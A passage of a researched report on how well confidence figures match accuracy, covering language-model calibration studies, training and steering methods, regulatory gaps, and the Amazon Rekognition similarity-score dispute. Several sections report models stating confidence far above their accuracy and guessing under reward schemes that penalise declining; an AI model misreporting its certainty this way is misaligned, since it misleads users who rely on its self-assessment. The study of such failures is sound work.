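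A Georgia court reached the opposite result in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. Among other reasons, the court found it unreasonable for the journalist to take the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT can give inaccurate information. This general warning helped OpenAI in court, but it is as uninformative to users as a constant confidence score, since it appears with right and wrong answers alike.

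Neither the AI Act, as amended in 2026, nor the Texas and FTC orders require anyone to show that a language model's stated confidence is calibrated. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models, and the FDA has only asked for comments on how to test it in medical devices.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, lets the attorney general demand information from a company when investigating a complaint. This includes any metrics the company uses to evaluate its AI system's performance and the system's known limitations. A developer that has measured calibration would have to hand over the results if the attorney general demanded them, but the law doesn't require developers to measure it.

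## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

In 2026, several research groups measured the calibration of language models' stated confidence. The results depend on the model and, even more, on how hard the questions are. Two models that ranked highest on one benchmark had calibration errors of about 50 percentage points on another.

### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends each question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certain and 25 means a random guess among four options. The model writes this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so anyone who can type a question can get one.

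Token probabilities are harder to get. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probabilities of the letters A to D where the model gives its answer, then rescale them to add up to 100%. If the four letters have 60%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the rescaled figure for A is 60/80, or 75%. This works less well with free text because the model may split its probability between two wordings of the same fact.

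The developer decides whether outsiders see these probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) got probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o and none from its o3.

A tester can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how often it gives the most common answer. If seven of ten answers give 1848 as the year of a treaty, the confidence is 70%. The tester has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same. A model that has learned a false date may well repeat it all ten times, which would give the wrong answer a confidence of 100%.

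| Method | What it takes | Available for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | One answer | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Access granted by the developer | Sometimes, and often only in part |
| Agreement across samples | Perhaps ten answers | Yes, at about ten times the cost |
| Reading the internal state | The model's weights | No |

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is the easiest method, but it may also be the worst calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, then confidence expressed in words, with stated numbers last. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports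 a similar gap on a knowledge test in African languages, where the expected calibration error was 0.56 for stated numbers and 0.43 for token probabilities, both very poor. In English, the two methods did about equally well.

But Michael and colleagues found the stated number slightly better than token probabilities in most of their comparisons on GPT-4o and two Llama models. They note that this is probably because their models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, C is almost certain to come next, whether or not it is right. On competition math problems, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured errors of 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated numbers. Token probabilities therefore seem most useful when a model answers straight away, which models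 built to reason at length don't do.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no developer could train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories: physical puzzles (where is the marble after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it?), calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. A refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model couldn't improve its score by declining the hard questions.

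The table shows seven of the models and a human volunteer. The fourth column, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is the Brier score that results from using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
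| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone give little support for this, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tie to three decimals and both scores vary between runs. Calibration error smoothed over the bins separates them more clearly, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. But GPT-5 Standard is slightly better than Opus on the ordinary binned error, so which model is best calibrated depends on the measure.

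Opus does better than Gemini when stated confidence is compared with a constant. Gemini's Brier score benefits from its higher accuracy, and its stated confidence improves on the constant by only 0.040. Opus's stated confidence improves on it by 0.079, about twice as much, so it is more helpful to a user who wants to know which answers to check.

The benchmark's baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models do worse than that, but guessing is an odd standard for models that are right most of the time. Only three models, the last three in the table, do no better than they would by always stating a confidence equal to their own accuracy. A user of Flash-Lite would be much better off ignoring its stated confidence and assuming that every answer has a 55% chance of being right. Nearly all its confidence levels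 were either close to 25% or above 80%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong.

More computation helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. They were therefore underconfident, and the questions were perhaps not quite unknowable.

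One person wrote all the questions, in English, and the human baseline comes from a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of large differences, such as the one between Opus and Flash-Lite, than of how the top models rank.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their planned analysis in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But this overconfidence of nine points is an average of quite different results, as two of the models show:

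| Question set | GPT-4o: stated | GPT-4o: right | o3: stated | o3: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the law school test | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| Judging given answers, about half of them false | 76% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| Reading questions from the SAT | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| School science | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the test where it got 36% right than on the one where it got 93% right. The reasoning model o3 solved the logic puzzles but was underconfident on them. Difficulty depends on the model, so a puzzle that is hard for a person may be easy for o3.

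LifeEval is a new test designed to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death and states how confident it is that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supply the true probability, so LifeEval has the unusual advantage that even a single stated confidence can be checked. If a model states 60% and the tables give 35%, its confidence is 25 percentage points too high.

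When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81% and the true probability was 92%. People show the same "hard-easy effect", with overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely. In the extreme case, a model whose stated confidence is always 80% is 20 points overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and 15 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

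The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15. Some of them may have memorized the life tables in their training data. An automated check found strong signs of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of o3's. But it found them in only 0.1% of the answers of Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose calibration error was also 0.04, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. The hard-easy effect remained among answers without such signs.

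The researchers dropped 54 answers in which a model wrote something like "maybe" instead of choosing, and kept only questions that every model had answered in the right format. That left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. As with the intelligence forecasts that said "could", the excluded answers may differ from the rest, which matters for anyone who wants to reuse the method.

### The newest models

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions on which models also state their confidence. Scale AI, one of its makers, derives a root-mean-square calibration error from those numbers. This is similar to expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root, so large gaps count for more. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists these results from early 2026:

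| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

A model that stated 80% confidence in every answer and was right 34% of the time would have an error of 46 points, the same as Opus. So the two models with the best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench are badly overconfident here, as the hard-easy effect would predict. Some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the answer key. An outside investigation suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model looks overconfident when it confidently gives the correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong.

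Newer models have replaced most of these, and comparable calibration figures for them appear to be scarce. Developers and testers more often report how much a model makes up. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that the company's larger Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. The model that knows the most therefore isn't necessarily the best at declining when it doesn't know. Neither result shows whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

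### Why the stated number drifts from accuracy

A language model learns to write "I'm 90% sure" from texts in which people write it. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), such texts teach the model how people talk about being sure, but not how often those people are right. Rounding in the LifeEval answers suggests this, since 91% of the chat models' numbers were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. A model's stated confidence may also not take account of the answer it has just given, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites research that traces part of the overconfidence to this.

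Later training can raise a model's stated confidence. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, this may teach the model to report more confidence. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the base version of one Llama model stated an average confidence of about 45% to 52%, depending on the test, while the version trained to follow instructions stated 88%. A Qwen model's average rose from 60–67% to 88%, but a Mistral model's hardly changed. A rise doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, because the trained versions may also get more answers right.

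Terranova and colleagues found that this later stage of training, often called instruction tuning, improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement across samples. Training may improve stated confidence and still leave it too high, because a raw model starts out very bad at answering questions about its own confidence.

Tests and training rewards also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right should always guess. Over 1,000 such questions it would earn about 200 points and give 800 wrong answers, while a model that declined them all would earn nothing. If a wrong answer cost w points, a guess would pay only when the chance of being right exceeded

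w / (1 + w)

so with a penalty of three points the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Scale AI stresses the importance of calibration error but ranks models on its leaderboard by accuracy.

This incentive explains why a model answers when it should decline. The model could still guess and add "20% sure", but a reward based only on the answer doesn't encourage this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on math problems with a reward for right answers only, as reported in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Its accuracy in math rose from 59% to 64%. On other kinds of questions, its accuracy slipped from 45% to 44% and its calibration error grew from 0.47 to 0.52.

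### What the model registers internally

Miao and Ungar looked for the reason in the model's internal state, the list of thousands of numbers that represents the text so far at each layer. They had three open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers for each question. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, to predict that share before the model started answering.

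The probe worked fairly well. In the Qwen model, its output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy when the researchers grouped questions by how often the model got them right. A second probe could predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states. In the Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The model's internal signal of its chance of being right therefore seems to be almost unrelated to the confidence it states.

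Comparing one direction per signal can miss a connection that involves several directions, so the researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

They conclude that the problem is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". That goes a bit far, because the accuracy probe explained only about 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, so even a model that reported its internal signal faithfully would often misjudge its own accuracy. But other work supports their main point. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the small model Gemma 3 4B and measured an AUROC of 0.55 for stated confidence, barely better than chance, and up to 0.84 for probes of the internal state.

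When the Qwen model had to rate its confidence without solving the problem, its internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", which is a little misleading because their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model's written reasoning can't have caused the change. The result is also in some tension with LifeEval and ConfidenceBench, where models that reasoned more were better calibrated. Those models were larger, and nobody seems to have established whether their confidence and accuracy directions behave the same way.

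### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An outside user of a closed model can't retrain it but can correct its stated confidence. She collects questions with known answers, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, and fits a formula to apply to new answers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* mentions the standard method, temperature scaling. For right-or-wrong answers, this method uses the same formula that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian intelligence forecasts, with the exponent a written as 1/T. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence by making the probabilities less extreme; the Canadian analysts were underconfident and needed the opposite correction. With T = 2, a stated 90% becomes 75% and 99% becomes 91%.

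The correction preserves the order of the answers, so it can't improve discrimination. It also can't move a number from one side of 50% to the other, which GPT-4o would have needed on the logic puzzles, where it stated 86% on average and was right 36% of the time. A more flexible formula could lower 86% to 36%, but if it preserves order, it can't also raise 79% to 93%, as the reading questions would require. These are averages over whole tests, but they illustrate why a correction fitted to one kind of question can make the numbers worse on another.

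Published evidence that this method alone improves stated confidence is hard to find. Alves and Vermeersch used rescaling to cut a Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, but they applied it to a classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. A related approach, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers instead of a single probability. It uses the known questions to choose the set's size so that, say, 90% of the sets contain the right answer. Its guarantee also depends on the new questions resembling the old ones.

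The wording of the request can also affect calibration. In a published method called SteerConf, the user asks for confidence several times, with instructions that range from cautious to confident, and combines the results. When Miao and Ungar tried it on math problems, the calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.20 for Qwen, but rose from 0.15 to 0.46 for Llama. A correction fitted under one wording may therefore fail under another, and the user should refit it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

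### A negative result on a small model

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that better matched its accuracy, and registered the plan and its stopping rule beforehand. Before this training, the model gave close to its maximum confidence for 98% of trivia questions and got 57% right. For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli collected ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

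The training failed. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, its accuracy dropped by nearly eight points, and the registered rule required stopping. Cacioli attributes the failure to a filter that had removed most of the questions with low confidence targets. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model learned to state 95%.

In an exploratory second attempt without the filter, the AUROC rose to 0.77. It stayed at 0.50 in a control with randomly shuffled targets, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The trained model stated only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%, and its answers were right 77% and 22% of the time, respectively. It therefore had good discrimination but poor calibration, which correction on held-out data can fix. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would lower the Brier score from about 0.206 to 0.175.

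Accuracy on trivia was again more than seven points lower than before training. It had fallen just as much with the filter, so the false answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that wasn't part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy there rose from 54% to 77%, an effect so large for training on confidence that it needs replication. The control can't establish whether the effect is real, because only 66 of its 498 answers were in a readable format.

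### Rewarding honest numbers

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct route. The model tries many answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. One method, RLCR, combines a point for being right with the Brier penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90% gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% gets −0.01. If the true chance of being right is q, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q, which gives q². Since q² rises with q, the model still gains from finding answers that are more likely to be right.

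Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely state low confidence, which is a practical obstacle because reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%. They prove that the training pressure on each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already uses it.

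Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and it states 95% confidence in 999 of 1,000 tries and 20% in the other. Stating 20% earns a far better reward, but training pushes the model toward 20% 250 times more weakly than if it stated both numbers equally often. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39% lower on a harder math test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10% lower.

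Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model first produces 50 answers to each question. The target confidence for each answer is the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 answers that were right and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training uses every target value equally often, and the model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers. Like Cacioli's second attempt, this gives the model plenty of examples of low confidence.

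The training questions were all math problems. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on eight math tests and eight non-math tests, mostly of general knowledge and reading.

| Training | Calibration error, math | AUROC, math | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Brier score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
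| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Adding CalibSFT to RLCR greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy. CalibSFT also improved the results of four other reinforcement learning methods and of a second model from a different family. It reduced the hard-easy effect as well. Across the eight math tests, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 with RLCR alone to 0.96 with both methods, and across the new tasks it rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

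Much of the benefit disappears on new tasks, though. A calibration error of 0.18 means that the stated confidence is typically 18 points away from the actual accuracy. The trained model got 46% of the new questions right, so stating 46% confidence on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.248, not much worse than the model's 0.232. RLCR alone did worse than this constant. A company that trains a model on math and then uses it for legal questions should expect confidence numbers that are less inflated than before but not much more informative.

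Wang and colleagues also varied how the model expresses its confidence, using probabilities, whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the words "low", "medium" and "high". CalibSFT helped in every format. But they trained the model separately for each one, so the results don't show what happens when a user rephrases the question or asks for the model's confidence in a way it wasn't trained on.

### Steering the internal state

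Miao and Ungar change the model's internal state while it writes its confidence, without retraining it. They ask about the same question with 11 different instructions, some of which lead to high stated confidence and some to low. The average difference between the internal states in the two cases is a "steering vector". The stated confidence rises when they add this vector to the internal state and falls when they subtract it.

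The method uses the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model will get a question right, then corrects the estimate using held-out data. It then chooses the steering strength that should make the model state the corrected estimate. It applies the steering in a separate run that asks only for confidence, because steering the model while it solved the problem made its answers worse.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
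|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These errors aren't directly comparable with those in the other studies, because Miao and Ungar average the stated confidence over 50 runs per question and compare it with the share of correct answers in another 50 runs. This averaging removes much of the noise that a user who sees only one answer would face.

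The table also covers only math problems. The researchers applied steering vectors from math to three other tests. On MMLU, they could move Llama's average confidence anywhere from 4% to 76%, but Qwen's only from 58% to 69%. This shows that steering can change confidence on new tasks, at least in some models, but not that it can make confidence match accuracy there. That would also require the accuracy probe to work on new tasks, and the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on internal states gave scores that were too low on new questions.

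Anyone who can use this method has access to the model's weights and already has the probe's estimate, so they could display that estimate next to the answer. Steering is mainly useful if the confidence has to appear in the model's own words, for example in a conversation with a patient.

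## What goes wrong when regulators and engineers mean different things

A demand for confidence can be tested only when someone has settled all six parts of a criterion. The table shows who first settled each part in six of the cases described so far. L stands for a statute or binding regulation, and S for a supervisor, a standards body or established trade practice. "Missing" means there is no common answer, so each firm or agency chooses its own or has none.

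| | Event | Reference truth | Population | Statistic | Pass mark | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home valuation | Estimate within 10% of market value (S) | Usually the sale price (S) | Missing | Share within 10% (S) | Missing | Missing |
| Default estimates (PD) | Default within a year (L) | The bank's record of defaults (S) | Customers not in default at the start of the year (S) | Jeffreys p-value (S) | Missing | The bank investigates (S) |
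| Value-at-risk | Loss exceeds the VaR (S) | The day's profit or loss (S) | Last 250 trading days (S) | Number of exceptions (S) | Four (S) | More capital (S) |
| Glucose meters | Reading within 15%, or 20%, of the true value (S) | Laboratory value (S) | At least 350 ordinary users (S) | Share of readings (S) | 95% and 99% (S) | No clearance for sale (L) |
| Diagnostic software | Right diagnosis (S) | Missing | Target patients (L) | Sensitivity and specificity (S) | Missing | No authorization for sale (L) |
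| Official probability words | The forecast event happens (S) | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The law did not supply a statistic or a pass mark in any of the six cases. A committee of supervisors designed the VaR test, which national rules later made binding. The law's main contribution was the consequence for medical devices, which generally can't be sold without the FDA's agreement.

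When a legal requirement leaves something undefined, the gap does less harm if someone outside the firm reviews how the firm fills it. The maker of diagnostic software proposes its own performance goals, but the FDA can reject them before the product is sold. By contrast, a lender that sets its own pass mark for home valuations may never have to defend it.

Only the rows for value-at-risk and glucose meters are complete. In both cases the reference value arrives quickly and few people dispute it, because a bank knows its profit or loss every evening and a laboratory can test a blood sample the same day. The row for official probability words is the emptiest, although ODNI and the IPCC assigned numbers to those words, a step the other regimes could skip because their models already produce numbers.

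### Six misreadings and what they cost

An audit can justify trust in a lender's controls without showing how likely a particular valuation is to be right. Suppose an investor buys mortgages from a lender whose controls "ensure a high level of confidence", and takes this to mean that nearly every valuation is close. The lender's files may be in perfect order even though a third of its valuations are off by more than 10%, and the investor then pays too much for the loans.

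The opposite mistake is to accept a score as evidence of assurance. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a face recognition service called Rekognition. AWS's 2019 post *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* calls the confidence score "a measure of how much trust the systems place in their results". But the score doesn't measure the training of the officer who reads the result or the reliability of the records that link a photo to a name, so a police chief who relies on the score alone leaves both unchecked.

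Doctors can also misread a confidence interval. In the IDx-DR trial, the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and a doctor might take the 95% as the chance that a patient's result is right. But only 73% of the patients the software flagged had the disease, so a doctor who skipped the follow-up exam would misdiagnose about a quarter of the flagged patients.

A cautious estimate causes trouble when it goes to a department that expects an unbiased one. A bank's risk staff may add 30% to a borrower's estimated probability of default so that the bank holds enough capital. If the pricing team and then the lending team each add another 30%, because each thinks the figure it received is unbiased, the final figure is 2.2 times the original estimate. A sound borrower then pays too much or gets no loan. Passing on the unbiased estimate and the margin as separate numbers would prevent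 this.

The last two misreadings are common in face recognition. One is to treat a similarity score as a probability, which was at the center of the dispute over Rekognition. The other is to treat a pooled result as a promise to every subgroup, and British police software provides a clear example. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the program that police use to search custody photos. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images with photos of 401 volunteers. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer's own photo was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. With the threshold at 0.8, the results were:

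| Volunteers | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false match rates for men and women, 1.5% and 3.8%, imply an overall rate of about 2.7%. A police force that promised false matches in fewer than 3% of searches would meet that limit overall, even though the rate for Black women was more than three times the limit. The figure for White volunteers almost certainly rests on no more than one false match, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

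As the National Physical Laboratory notes, the risk of a false match falls on people in the database rather than the person in the search photo, and some people in the database are more likely than others to turn up as candidates.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested whether Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, would confuse members of Congress with people who had been arrested. The group built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it with a photo of every sitting member, using Amazon's default match settings. Rekognition matched 28 members with photos of other people (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

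Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 of 107 members of color, or 10%, compared with 17 of the other 428 members, or 4%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred tests.

Rekognition's default threshold was 80%, so it reported only matches that scored at least 80 out of 100. The USA Today report *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (Suppe, 2018) described this as "80 percent certainty or more". Amazon interpreted the number the same way. Its statement that day, reprinted in full in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, defined the threshold as "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match". Amazon considered 80% acceptable for photos of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people,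 and said it advised police to use at least 95%.

The next day, the advice changed. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018), a senior manager at AWS, recommended at least 99% confidence for law enforcement, with the match serving as only one piece of evidence. Wood also reported that Amazon had repeated the test at 99% with a much larger database of 850,000 faces. According to GeekWire, the repeat test found no misidentifications.

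The ACLU (2018) replied that evening that Amazon had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. It had also found a page on Amazon's website that showed an 80% score for "Face-Based User Verification", a way of identifying people. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), lists a fourth figure, 85%, which an earlier Amazon post, published with a police customer, used to look for persons of interest.

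Six months later, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold. Business Insider, citing the Washington Post, reported that deputies saw five possible matches for each search, without scores. The office said it treated the results as leads and never took enforcement action on a match alone. An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% threshold wasn't irresponsible use. According to POGO, Amazon first defended the sheriff's practice, then went back to recommending 99% for any search that could threaten civil liberties.

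In June 2020, Amazon stopped police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. It later told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed this moratorium.

### What the 80% measured

AWS's Rekognition service finds the face in each photo, crops and aligns it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector. It compares two vectors and returns a score from 0, for very little similarity, to 100. According to *Rekognition face matching*, AWS's 2024 description of the service, the customer decides which score counts as a match.

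The 80 was therefore a position on Amazon's own scale. According to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), similarity scores "cannot be interpreted as likelihoods, probabilities, or a 'percentage match.'" No standard governs them. Many developers use a range of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but others use 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3. Slides by Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, include two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One vendor's program scored the pair at 6803.72 and another's at 0.4118. Both scores are a "strong match", because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high. Scores are easier to mistake for percentages when the scale ends at 100.

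Amazon's own documents make it easier to confuse similarity with probability. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* defines a face-match score as a measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, but explains a score of 95% as "95% similarity". AWS's technical reference *SearchFaces* uses both "similarity score" and "confidence" for face matches.

The ACLU's result shows how much the two meanings can differ. If scores of 80 and above had been calibrated probabilities, at least 22 of 28 such matches should have been right. All 28 were wrong, presumably because hardly any members of Congress were in the database. With different people in the searches, matches with the same scores would have been right much more often. Suppose the software finds 90% of the people who are in the database and, as in the ACLU's test, returns a false match for 5.2%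 of those who aren't.

| People searched for who are in the database | Right matches per 1,000 searches | False matches | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 26 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 47 | 66% |
| 1% | 9 | 52 | 15% |
| None | 0 | 52 | 0% |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row. Even if Amazon had calibrated its scores for one police force, they could have been badly wrong for another.

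The size of the database matters too. NIST notes that searches of larger databases tend to produce higher scores, because larger databases contain more people who look alike. AWS reports that an outside laboratory tested Rekognition at a threshold of 95 with sharp, well-lit photos. In the worst of six demographic groups, 99.99988% of pairs showing different people scored below the threshold, which leaves 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. A search compares one face with every face in the database, so at this rate a search of 25,000 faces would return 0.03 false matches on average, and a search of 850,000 would return about one. The British police database has more than 19 million custody photos, and a search of that many faces would return about 23.

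### What the two tests left open

The ACLU tested only the default setting, so its result doesn't show how many errors would have remained at 95% or 99%, or whether the racial gap would have persisted. The result is good evidence of what customers get with the default, which was fair to test because many customers don't change it.

More importantly, Amazon reported the rerun's false matches but not how many correct matches the software found. The software would also have misidentified no one if the threshold were so high that it never returned a match. In the sheriff's training slides, a correct match had a score of 96.03, so deputies would not have seen it at a 99% threshold. Even with no false matches in the rerun, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% of searches if Amazon searched for all 535 members.

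Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), published three months before the dispute, quotes Grother's view that a single percentage can't express the accuracy of face recognition. The standard practice is to plot false matches against missed matches. The National Physical Laboratory reported both for the British software. Without a threshold, the right photo came first in 99.9% of searches for people in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software found only 91.9% of the correct ones. It found 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black volunteers, so the higher threshold removed the disparity in false matches but exposed one in missed matches.

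Neither the ACLU nor Amazon tested the software the way the sheriff's office used it. The National Academies explain that criminal investigators usually set no threshold, and the software returns a list of the most similar faces whether or not the right person is in the database. The error rate then depends on the officer who looks through the list. Measuring it would require officers, realistic photos and some searches for people who aren't in the database. The argument over 80% and 99% thresholds could not establish how often deputies picked the wrong person.

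### The case for leaving the word vague

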